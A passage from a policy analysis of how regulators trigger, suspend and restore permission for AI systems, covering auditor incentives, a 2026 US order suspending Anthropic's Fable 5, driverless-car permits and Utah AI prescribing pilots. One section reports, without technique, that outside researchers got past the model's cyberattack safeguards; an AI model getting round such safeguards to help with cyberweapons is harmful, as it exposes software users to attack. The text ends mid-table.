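Publishing decisions lets outsiders look for the patterns that Hill found. Bank supervisors have a reason to keep ratings secret, because news of a weak one could cause depositors to withdraw their money. But secrecy also distorts research. *Supervisory Discipline and Bank Capital Management* (Fissel, Jacewitz and colleagues, 2017) used confidential records of informal actions, such as private agreements to fix a problem, which are far more numerous than formal orders. It found that before the 2008 crisis, studies using only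 the public orders substantially overestimated what those orders achieved.

Delaying disclosure avoids most of the harm. A bank regulator could release its ratings after, say, five years. AI companies don't face a run by depositors, so their regulator could publish most decisions immediately. It could withhold only the details that would help attackers, until the developer has fixed the weakness.

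### Changing who pays the auditor

Regulators often rely on private auditors, who may be open to capture themselves if the company they check is also their customer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy with Gujarat's pollution board in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year and reported the readings to the Board. As safeguards, the rules required auditors to renew their certification every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed them to be decertified for false reports. Yet plants could buy an audit for less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

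The experiment covered 473 plants, and 3ie, one of its funders, puts the number in the new system at 233. The researchers changed four things for those plants:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- They sent an independent agency, unannounced, to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings.
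- In the second year, they linked the auditors' pay to their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit, often placing them just below it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't paying them, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

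Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the fall came from the plants with the highest readings. Credible audits posed the greatest risk to those plants because the Board reserved its harshest penalties for them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most, though they have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. A regulator that copied only the random assignment, without the repeat measurements, might get a much smaller improvement.

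### Who should choose and pay an AI auditor?

Two Californian measures raise the same question. SB 813 provides for independent organisations that verify AI systems. An early version, from 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify models, and would have given developers with a certificate a defence in some lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors. Its 2025 text required auditors to enrol with a state agency and gave the public a way to report misconduct.

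Approval and registration can keep out unqualified auditors, but Gujarat's auditors were certified too. Who picks the auditor for each job and who pays matter more. If developers can choose among several approved verifiers, a verifier that fails too many models will lose customers to one that fails fewer. Attaching a legal defence to the certificate makes it more valuable and so increases the pressure to pass models. Reports of misconduct from the public are a weak substitute for repeat measurements, because outsiders seldom see how an auditor tested a model. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 carry the same risk if developers choose their own auditors.

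California could assign auditors at random from its registry and collect the cost of the audits from developers in advance. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten developers each need a $1.5 million audit and that a second team repeats two of the ten in full. The total is $18 million, or $1.8 million per developer. Repeating one audit in five adds 20 percent to the cost, which seems modest for a certificate that could affect lawsuits or a decision to suspend a model.

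But auditing AI is harder than measuring smoke. Two competent auditors can honestly disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, so a bonus for agreeing with the second team might encourage auditors to give the conventional answer. The regulator could tie pay only to results that another team can reproduce, such as the share of dangerous requests a model answered under recorded settings. It would also need enough qualified auditors with no ties to the developer or its competitors, but the field is young, so the random draw may sometimes be between two or three firms.

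## Stopping a deployed model in an emergency: the 2026 US order against Fable 5

An official who learns of a serious flaw in a model already in use may have very little time for audits, appeals and written reasons. The US government faced this problem in June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. It used a power that requires no published test or advance notice, and customers worldwide lost access to two models for 18 days.

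### From release to shutdown

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

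Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recounts that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that a 24-hour scramble followed. At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model inside or outside the United States.

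Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

Anthropic and the government met the following Monday. By then more than 100 cybersecurity experts had demanded a reversal (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*). On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. As conditions, Anthropic promised to search its own products for weaknesses, involve officials in planning later releases and tell them about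 malicious users, according to *The Weekly Inference*, a column by the law firm Steptoe.

### A licence requirement in a letter

US export law covers technical information as well as physical goods. Giving controlled information to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security normally controls an item by publishing a rule, as the government did with its limits on supercomputers. The bureau can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

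According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter to Anthropic cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the bureau require a licence when it sees an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Both are standards, so an official can apply them without naming a test, scoring the model or comparing it with other products. This lets the government act against a flaw that nobody foresaw.

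These powers less clearly cover the use of an AI model over the internet. When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on a server and only text crosses the border. Mayer Brown points to three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the law already covered it.

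Rozenshtein nevertheless considered the legal basis plausible, because answers that help someone build a cyberweapon might themselves count as controlled technology. That argument supports a ban on certain answers better than a ban on all foreign use. The wider ban is justified only if the model's safeguards can't reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which the two sides disputed.

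Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued the US government over the order on June 23. The company had built its platform on Fable 5 and said it had a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It argued that no statute the government could rely on authorized the order. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance.

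The government lifted the controls a week later. No report of a ruling had appeared by early December 2026, and a court might well decide there is nothing left to rule on. If so, the next company to receive such a letter will face the same legal uncertainty.

### How serious was the flaw?

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. Rozenshtein relays Sacks's claim that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated the flaw. Sacks said the flaw could help make a cyberweapon work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused.

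There is a good argument for acting quickly on those facts. By Anthropic's own account, the model underneath Fable 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Only safeguards kept this ability from the public, and outsiders got past some of them within three days. Officials couldn't know on a Friday afternoon how much further the same method would go. Amazon competes with Anthropic, but it also had a reason not to exaggerate, because it is a major investor in the company and sells it computing power.

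Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. The demonstration it reviewed had shown a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Before the launch, the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic also warned that applying the same standard to its competitors would essentially stop all new frontier releases.

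Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in comparison tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same.

The comparison is strong evidence that the demonstration itself gave attackers little they didn't already have, but weaker evidence about what a determined attacker might have achieved with the same method. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing office, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That would support Anthropic's case considerably, but Anthropic is the only source for it.

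Some basic facts remain in dispute. Anthropic described the vulnerabilities as already known, but press reports summarised by Mayer Brown described access to previously unknown ones and working attack code. Anthropic's June 30 account also doesn't mention the request that Sacks says the company refused. An independent written finding could have settled both points.

The way the dispute ended doesn't show how large the danger was. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government may have lifted the controls because a real danger had passed, or because it had concluded that the danger was never large.

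### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the day of the partial exemption for Mythos 5. The government had asked OpenAI to start with a small group of partners, whose names the company had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and that the company did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". The administration cleared the model for a broad launch on July 8, twelve days after the announcement.

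Officials made this request without a licence requirement or any other formal order, but OpenAI had good reason to agree because the government had just forced a competitor's best model off the market. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the episodes amount to licensing without a statute, because the administration now decides when companies may release their strongest models and who gets them first. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had called the arrangement a de facto preapproval regime on the day of OpenAI's announcement.

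A staged release does much less harm than a recall, since no hospital or law firm yet depends on the model. It also gives officials time to look for flaws while few people can exploit them. The GPT-5.6 request suggests that officials could think of an option between full release and full withdrawal, but they had published no criteria for when to choose it or when to end it.

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
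|---|---|---|
| Stage | Already public | Before general release |
| Government's action | Licence requirement for all foreign nationals | Request to begin with a small group |
| Who lost access or had to wait | All customers | Customers outside the group |
| How long | 18 days | 12 days |
| Published test for ending it | None | None |

### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

On June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on frontier models. The order directed national security agencies to build a voluntary system for reviewing models before release. The section creating the system states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

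The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the review works. The agencies develop a classified benchmark for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government networks, decides which models meet the threshold. The government can then ask participating developers for up to 30 days' access to a model before they first release it to trusted partners.

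Officials could use a benchmark threshold as a fixed trigger for review and apply it consistently to every company. But if developers can't see the threshold, it gives them none of the predictability that usually justifies having one. The Federation also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models, and that the government publish criteria for trusted partners.

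Officials finished the detailed framework by their August 1 deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. Leading AI companies agreed to the framework at a meeting a few days later. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of its contents, based on reports and sources. The framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said that neither term had a clear definition.

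The government's review apparently excludes models with published weights. This spares their developers a review but also exempts strong Chinese models that worry the government. Some smaller American companies fear that customers will prefer a competitor's "government-approved" model.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), and no report of its release had appeared by early December. A coalition of groups from the left and the right had asked for its release in September, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan 2026). In October, two Democratic senators asked how far the industry had influenced the framework (Gold 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Several bills in Congress would replace the arrangement with a statute.

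Doubts about the testing office, CAISI (since renamed), have also grown. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its staff were asked to report informally to a White House office, although CAISI is meant to be independent within the Commerce Department. A company would find it harder to trust such an office's technical findings, and so would the public if the findings favoured the company.

### Judging the order by the four tests

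Speed was the order's main strength. About a day passed between Amazon's warning and the letter, and Anthropic disabled the models within hours. By comparison, California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report most critical incidents. Restoring access took much longer. Even the American organisations that used Mythos 5 to protect critical infrastructure waited two weeks.

Those organisations should probably not have lost access, because the flaw was in Fable 5's safeguards and Anthropic had knowingly given them a version with fewer safeguards. The order was also over-inclusive because it separated users by nationality. An American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to check passports, while a foreign engineer at Anthropic could not have helped to repair it. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* adds that allied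 governments had been relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in their critical systems.

The earlier formula for weighing false alarms against missed cases also applies to the suspension of Fable 5. Suppose, using invented figures, that each day of suspension costs users $20 million if the model is safe, and each day of leaving it in use costs $380 million if it is dangerous. Officials should then suspend the model if the chance of danger is above 5 percent. An official who put that chance at 15 percent on June 12 would have been right to suspend it, even on thin evidence.

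Officials have to update that estimate as evidence comes in. If tests on competing models had lowered it to 2 percent by June 15, each further day of suspension would have cost on average $12 million more than it saved, or $180 million in total by June 30. A suspension can therefore be reasonable at first but not if it goes on for long, so an emergency order needs a date on which officials must justify it again.

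Companies could hardly have predicted the order. *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute the day after the shutdown, argues that people should be able to know the rules before they act and that officials should stay within their clear legal authority. Some scholars had suggested that export law might one day apply to AI models, but Frazier saw no sign that developers were planning for it. The public learned of the order from Anthropic rather than the government.

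Other developers learned little more when the episode ended. In announcing the return, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. But officials never published the requirements for approval, so Google or Meta could not tell whether a safeguard that blocks 95 percent of attempts, or even 99 percent, would be enough.

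On consistency, Frazier asks why other developers received no letters if their models had similar abilities. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to send any. One possible answer is that a gap in Fable 5's safeguards might expose abilities that weaker models don't have, even if the first demonstration looked the same. The distinction would be sensible, but the government never set it out in a published decision.

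Without a set standard, it is hard to dispel the suspicion of favouritism. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models, and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order. This does not prove that the order was retaliation. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have done the same, but thinks this one's record leaves little reason to give it the benefit of the doubt. Rozenshtein calls the order a "standardless export letter" that rested on contested facts and personality conflicts.

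### Could a fixed trigger have caught the flaw?

A trigger based on training compute or the model's abilities would not have helped in June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so they would have had the same score. That score might have justified requiring strong safeguards before release, but it would not have changed when Amazon found a way past them.

A trigger based on tests of the safeguards comes closer. For example, a law could suspend any model that answered more than 1 percent of a fixed set of cyberattack requests. Fable 5 would probably have passed, because such a set can include only the methods testers already know, and thousands of hours of testing before the launch had missed this one. If the flaw was as grave as Sacks said, this would have been a missed case.

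The legislature could instead make every confirmed bypass a ground for suspension. This rule would have covered the flaw, but Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so the rule would probably lead to the suspension of every frontier model sooner or later. Some judgement of severity is therefore unavoidable. The scale Anthropic proposed afterwards would give that judgement a structure, though experts would still have to score each new flaw.

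Officials can, however, set the terms of the comparison before they know what the flaw will be. A rule might require them to repeat the demonstration on three widely available models within 72 hours. If all three gave the same help, the suspension would end unless officials showed in writing that the bypass could lead to something worse. Given Anthropic's results, Fable 5 could have returned by June 15. The exception is needed because a demonstration may reveal only part of a flaw. The rule would still be too lenient if all the available models were dangerous, because the suspension would end even though the help they gave was harmful.

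### What published criteria, reasons and review would have changed

Rasser proposes a statutory agency that would match its response to what it finds:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A repair and monitoring |
| Moderate help with misuse | Conditions on deployment, narrower access and more detailed logs |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and a required repair |
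| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

Anthropic's description of the flaw fits the first row of the table, so Fable 5 would have stayed available while the company trained its new classifier. Sacks's description fits the third or fourth row. Both sides could have seen from the table what they needed to prove, but officials would still have had to work out which description was true.

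The agency would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim. It could then impose a temporary order, which would lapse unless independent testers validated the finding and the agency issued a written decision within 30 days. Rasser puts the burden of proof on the government throughout. The whole Fable 5 shutdown would have fitted within the 30 days, so a legislature that wanted to shorten a similar episode would need an earlier deadline for the most severe measures. It could, for example, let a complete shutdown last only three days unless independent testers had confirmed the flaw.

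The need for secrecy does not rule out published criteria. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export rules have long stated public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could likewise publish the kinds of ability that justify a restriction and the evidence they require, without telling attackers how to get past a safeguard. De Mooy also wants developers to receive a written explanation and be able to appeal to a different authority, and wants models to be released by default if a pre-launch review misses its deadline.

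That default would depend heavily on the agency's resources. Rasser reports that CAISI has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024. It has completed more than 40 evaluations, but two emergencies in the same week might be too many. If it missed the deadline, a dangerous model could return to the market because nobody had finished testing it. A judge could be allowed to grant one short extension if the agency showed what remained to be tested.

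Courts would have to work faster as well. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the executive branch a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and judicial review. Legion filed its lawsuit 11 days into the shutdown, and the controls ended a week later. An ordinary lawsuit could settle the limits of the government's power in future cases, but judicial review would help a company that needs its model back only if the law guaranteed a hearing within days and let the judge see classified evidence in private.

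## Suspending and restoring permission in stages: driverless cars and AI prescribing

When the US government acted against Fable 5, it had no published steps between leaving the model available and forcing it off the market, and no published test for allowing it back. California and Utah have such steps for some AI systems. California decides where driverless cars may operate, and Utah lets AI systems issue some prescriptions under supervision that loosens as evidence builds.

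### How California grants and restricts a permit

A company needs a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run driverless cars on public roads. According to SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, only the DMV and the state's Public Utilities Commission, not cities, can grant or refuse permits.

The California DMV adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies to deploy its cars. Each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles for cars, according to the DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). To add a new type of road or a new area later, the company must test for another 25,000 miles.

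A company cannot get permission on mileage alone. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires it to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its cars are safe. The DMV must then be satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The mileage is too low to establish this. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles (an illustrative figure). By the bound for rare events, a car that completes 50,000 miles without one could still have a true rate as high as 60 per million. It would need about 750,000 miles without an injury crash to show that it was no worse than a human driver.

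The DMV's rules for taking permission away use similar wording. It can suspend, revoke or restrict a permit after 30 days' notice if it finds an unreasonable risk. It can act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", if the company has misrepresented safety information, or if the cars are under an open federal recall of their driving system. The grounds do not include a set number of crashes, and the DMV "may" act but does not have to.

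A restriction can reduce the fleet, close certain roads or areas to it, shorten its hours or put a human back in the car. A company that receives an immediate order has five days to request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force in the meantime. The DMV's director or a DMV employee conducts the hearing, so the department reviews its own order. To get the order lifted, the company has to explain how it has dealt with the fault, and the DMV must lift it once satisfied.

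### Cruise in 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the company showed them a video that ended when the car first stopped, and officials received the full footage ten days later. Lawyers hired by Cruise concluded that its staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection but had not told the officials about the dragging.

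On October 24 the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. In a statement quoted by Government Fleet, the DMV said, "There is no set time for a suspension." One ground was that the cars were "not safe for the public's operation", a phrase from the older rules in *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 228.20*. Another was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver.

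A trigger based on crash counts would have worked badly in this case, because it would have counted one crash, which a human driver had started, and missed the incomplete account. The DMV had good reason to treat that account as serious, because it relies heavily on companies' own records to judge whether their cars are safe.

Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days after the suspension, and its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 the company agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator and $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, and Cruise never resumed driverless passenger service in California.

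The DMV had first tried the milder step of asking Cruise to halve its fleet, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in August 2023, and the company agreed. The 2026 rules gave the DMV formal power to impose such restrictions, and it used that power against Waymo within seven months.

### Waymo's freeway restriction

Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced freeway rides for selected passengers in November 2025, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Waymo self-driving cars to hit Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay Area* (2025). Waymo paused the rides in May 2026 because of problems with construction zones. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones, and it resumed the rides later in the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

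On November 5 three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) notes that the order covers driverless testing as well as public rides. The order does not apply to city streets.

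The DMV pointed to "recurrent incursions" that earlier fixes had not stopped. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said nobody was hurt on Route 101. It then paused freeway rides in other states too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five affected areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

Before the cars return, the DMV wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. As of November 18, it had given no date for their return. Waymo was still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it was able to collect the evidence. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that by November 30 Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix. If the open recall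 concerns the driving system, the DMV has a separate ground for suspending the affected cars.

### Why a low crash rate did not prevent the restriction

Waymo has analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A trigger that suspended any company whose cars crashed more often than human drivers would not have come close to suspending Waymo.

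The November incidents could not have changed this, because a car that enters a closure and hits nobody does not add to the count of injury crashes. Even injuries would have made little difference. At 4 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had 1,080 over that distance and Waymo about 194. If each of the three cars on Route 101 had injured somebody, Waymo's total would have risen to about 197, still 81.7 percent fewer than human drivers.

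An average can also hide a dangerous setting. Suppose that 5 percent of Waymo's miles were on freeways and that its cars had twice as many injury crashes there as human drivers. The overall figure could still be 82 percent fewer, provided the cars had about 92 percent fewer on other roads. (There is no evidence that Waymo's freeway record is this bad.)

The 82 percent figure is still good evidence for letting Waymo's cars stay on city streets, as the DMV did, but it shows little about whether they can recognise a closed lane. A car that misses a closure could drive into road workers on foot. A lack of injuries so far does not prove much either. If 16 cars had entered closures and hurt nobody, the chance of an injury in each incursion could still be as high as 17 percent.

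Waymo's average safety advantage does count against the restriction in one way, because some passengers will travel with human drivers instead. Suppose Waymo would have driven 2 million freeway miles a month in California and its 82 percent advantage held there too. Human drivers would have about 8 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo would have between 1 and 2. If every passenger switched to a human driver, the restriction would cause six or seven extra injury crashes a month. It would be justified only if it prevented greater harm in work zones. One accident there could kill several workers, so a short restriction seems reasonable, but a long one would need better evidence.

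A count of incursions would have been a more useful trigger than the crash rate. If a rule had closed freeways to Waymo after a single new incursion following the company's report that it had fixed the fault, the closure would have taken effect on November 5, six days before the DMV acted. But probably nobody would have written that rule before the first incursions revealed the fault.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

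Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside a state rule for one company's AI product for up to 12 months and grant up to two 12-month extensions. The regulator responsible for the industry must agree. In October 2026, the state added pilots for acne prescriptions, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

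The acne pilot lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new prescriptions, starting at $4.99 a month, as described by Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Supervision loosens after a set number of patients, and the refill pilots of Legion Health and Doctronic follow the same pattern:

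| Pilot | Physician approves before issue | Physician reviews afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla Health, acne | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Weekly sample |
| Legion Health, refills | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000, with over 99% agreement | Monthly random sample |
| Doctronic, refills (original plan) | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

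The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that, in addition to reaching the count, a tool ordinarily has to reach a numerical rate of agreement with the physicians who check it. A tool that misses a benchmark stays at its current stage.

The office at first let Doctronic's pilot advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but it now requires 250 for each group of medicines. Under the original rule, a tool might have moved to lighter supervision after 240 blood pressure refills and 10 antidepressant refills, although 10 cases provide almost no evidence about how it handles antidepressants. Waymo's average has the same weakness, since it can combine plenty of evidence about some kinds of driving with very little about others.

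### What 100 error-free cases can prove

If physicians find no errors in Nolla's first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be about 3 percent. At that rate the AI would make about 12 errors among the next 400 patients, whose prescriptions a physician sees only afterwards.

The physicians may also miss errors, especially if they get used to agreeing with the AI. If they caught only 70 percent of errors, a clean record over 100 cases would be compatible with a true error rate of about 4.3 percent. The first 100 patients also may not include the difficult ones. For example, some acne creams are unsuitable in pregnancy. If 2 percent of patients were pregnant, there would be a 13 percent chance that none of the first 100 was.

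This may be good enough for acne creams, since most mistakes would cause irritation that stops when the patient stops using the cream. It would be much too weak for a drug such as flecainide, which controls heart rhythm and can be deadly if misused. Utah has removed flecainide from Doctronic's list.

Legion's percentages add a second check. More than 98 percent agreement over 250 requests allows at most four disagreements. An AI that physicians disagreed with 3 percent of the time would pass that stage about 13 percent of the time. It would almost certainly fail the next stage, which allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000, but by then about 30 doubtful refills could have reached patients.

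### Tightening supervision again

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board thought it was best placed to judge whether a refill met the standard of care, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The state refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. That reason was good for the first phase but would not hold in the later ones. The board can only advise, so the office that helped set up the pilot also decides whether to stop it.

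The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the office end the pilot at any time and for any reason. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the office may ask for fuller reports and a repair plan, and the agreement ends if the company can't offer an adequate plan. That clause does not automatically return the AI to an earlier phase. But the pilot has a fixed end date, so permission lapses unless officials extend it.

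An automatic step back would be easy to add. For example, a physician could check a sample of 20 prescriptions a week, and three errors within four weeks could restore the requirement that a physician approve each prescription before it is issued. If an update raised the AI's error rate from 1 to 5 percent, four weeks of checks would trigger this change about 77 percent of the time. If the error rate stayed at 1 percent, they would trigger it by chance about 5 percent of the time.

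That many false alarms would be hard to accept if each one shut the service down. Here a false alarm would only make the company pay for more of a physician's time, and patients would still get their prescriptions. A regulator with stages to choose from can therefore set a more sensitive trigger than a regulator that can only suspend. It could also restart the count whenever the company made a major change to the AI, since the first 100 cases tested an earlier version.

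### Which steps should a number govern?

Both states set numerical minimums for expansion and leave the decision to stop largely to judgement. This is a sensible default because a company can plan for 25,000 more miles or 250 more prescriptions, and officials under pressure to approve an expansion can point to the requirement. Reasons for stopping are harder to specify in advance. Few people drafting a rule would have thought of a car that drags a pedestrian while trying to park safely.

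Once a fault is known and easy to count, it can work better to suspend the system automatically at a set number of faults and let an official decide when it may return. Officials may become more reluctant to interrupt a service as more people depend on it, and Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune. The DMV could let Waymo back onto freeways on the condition that one more incursion automatically restores the restriction.

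Officials could also use a number to help decide when Waymo returns. If its supervised cars met 1,000 closures without trying to enter one, the true rate of attempted entries would probably be below 0.3 percent. But at that rate, a fleet that met 500 closures a week could still enter one or two of them. Officials would have to judge whether this was acceptable, and whether the closures in the test resembled the ones the cars had mishandled.

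A trigger set at one incursion would give Waymo a reason not to report that incursion. Since July 2026, however, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. When officers issue a notice without stopping the car, they also send a copy to the DMV, which can use it to check the company's count.

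## Deciding who may change or waive the trigger: AI companies' own thresholds

California's Department of Motor Vehicles decides when Waymo's cars may return to the freeways. The developer of a frontier model usually makes that kind of decision itself, using thresholds it has written. It judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and it can change the threshold's wording.

### How a company framework works

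A typical company safety framework names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards the company needs before a model gains that ability. The company commits to pausing development or release if the safeguards aren't ready. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended this structure in 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features company policies share.

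Most of these thresholds are standards, although companies use test scores to apply them. One of Anthropic's covers AI that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Even if a test measures how much a model raises their success rate, someone at the company still has to decide whether the increase is significant.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

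Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's central commitment, that the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fall behind. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls this a "binary trigger".

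The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records how the company revised its thresholds and safeguards:

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
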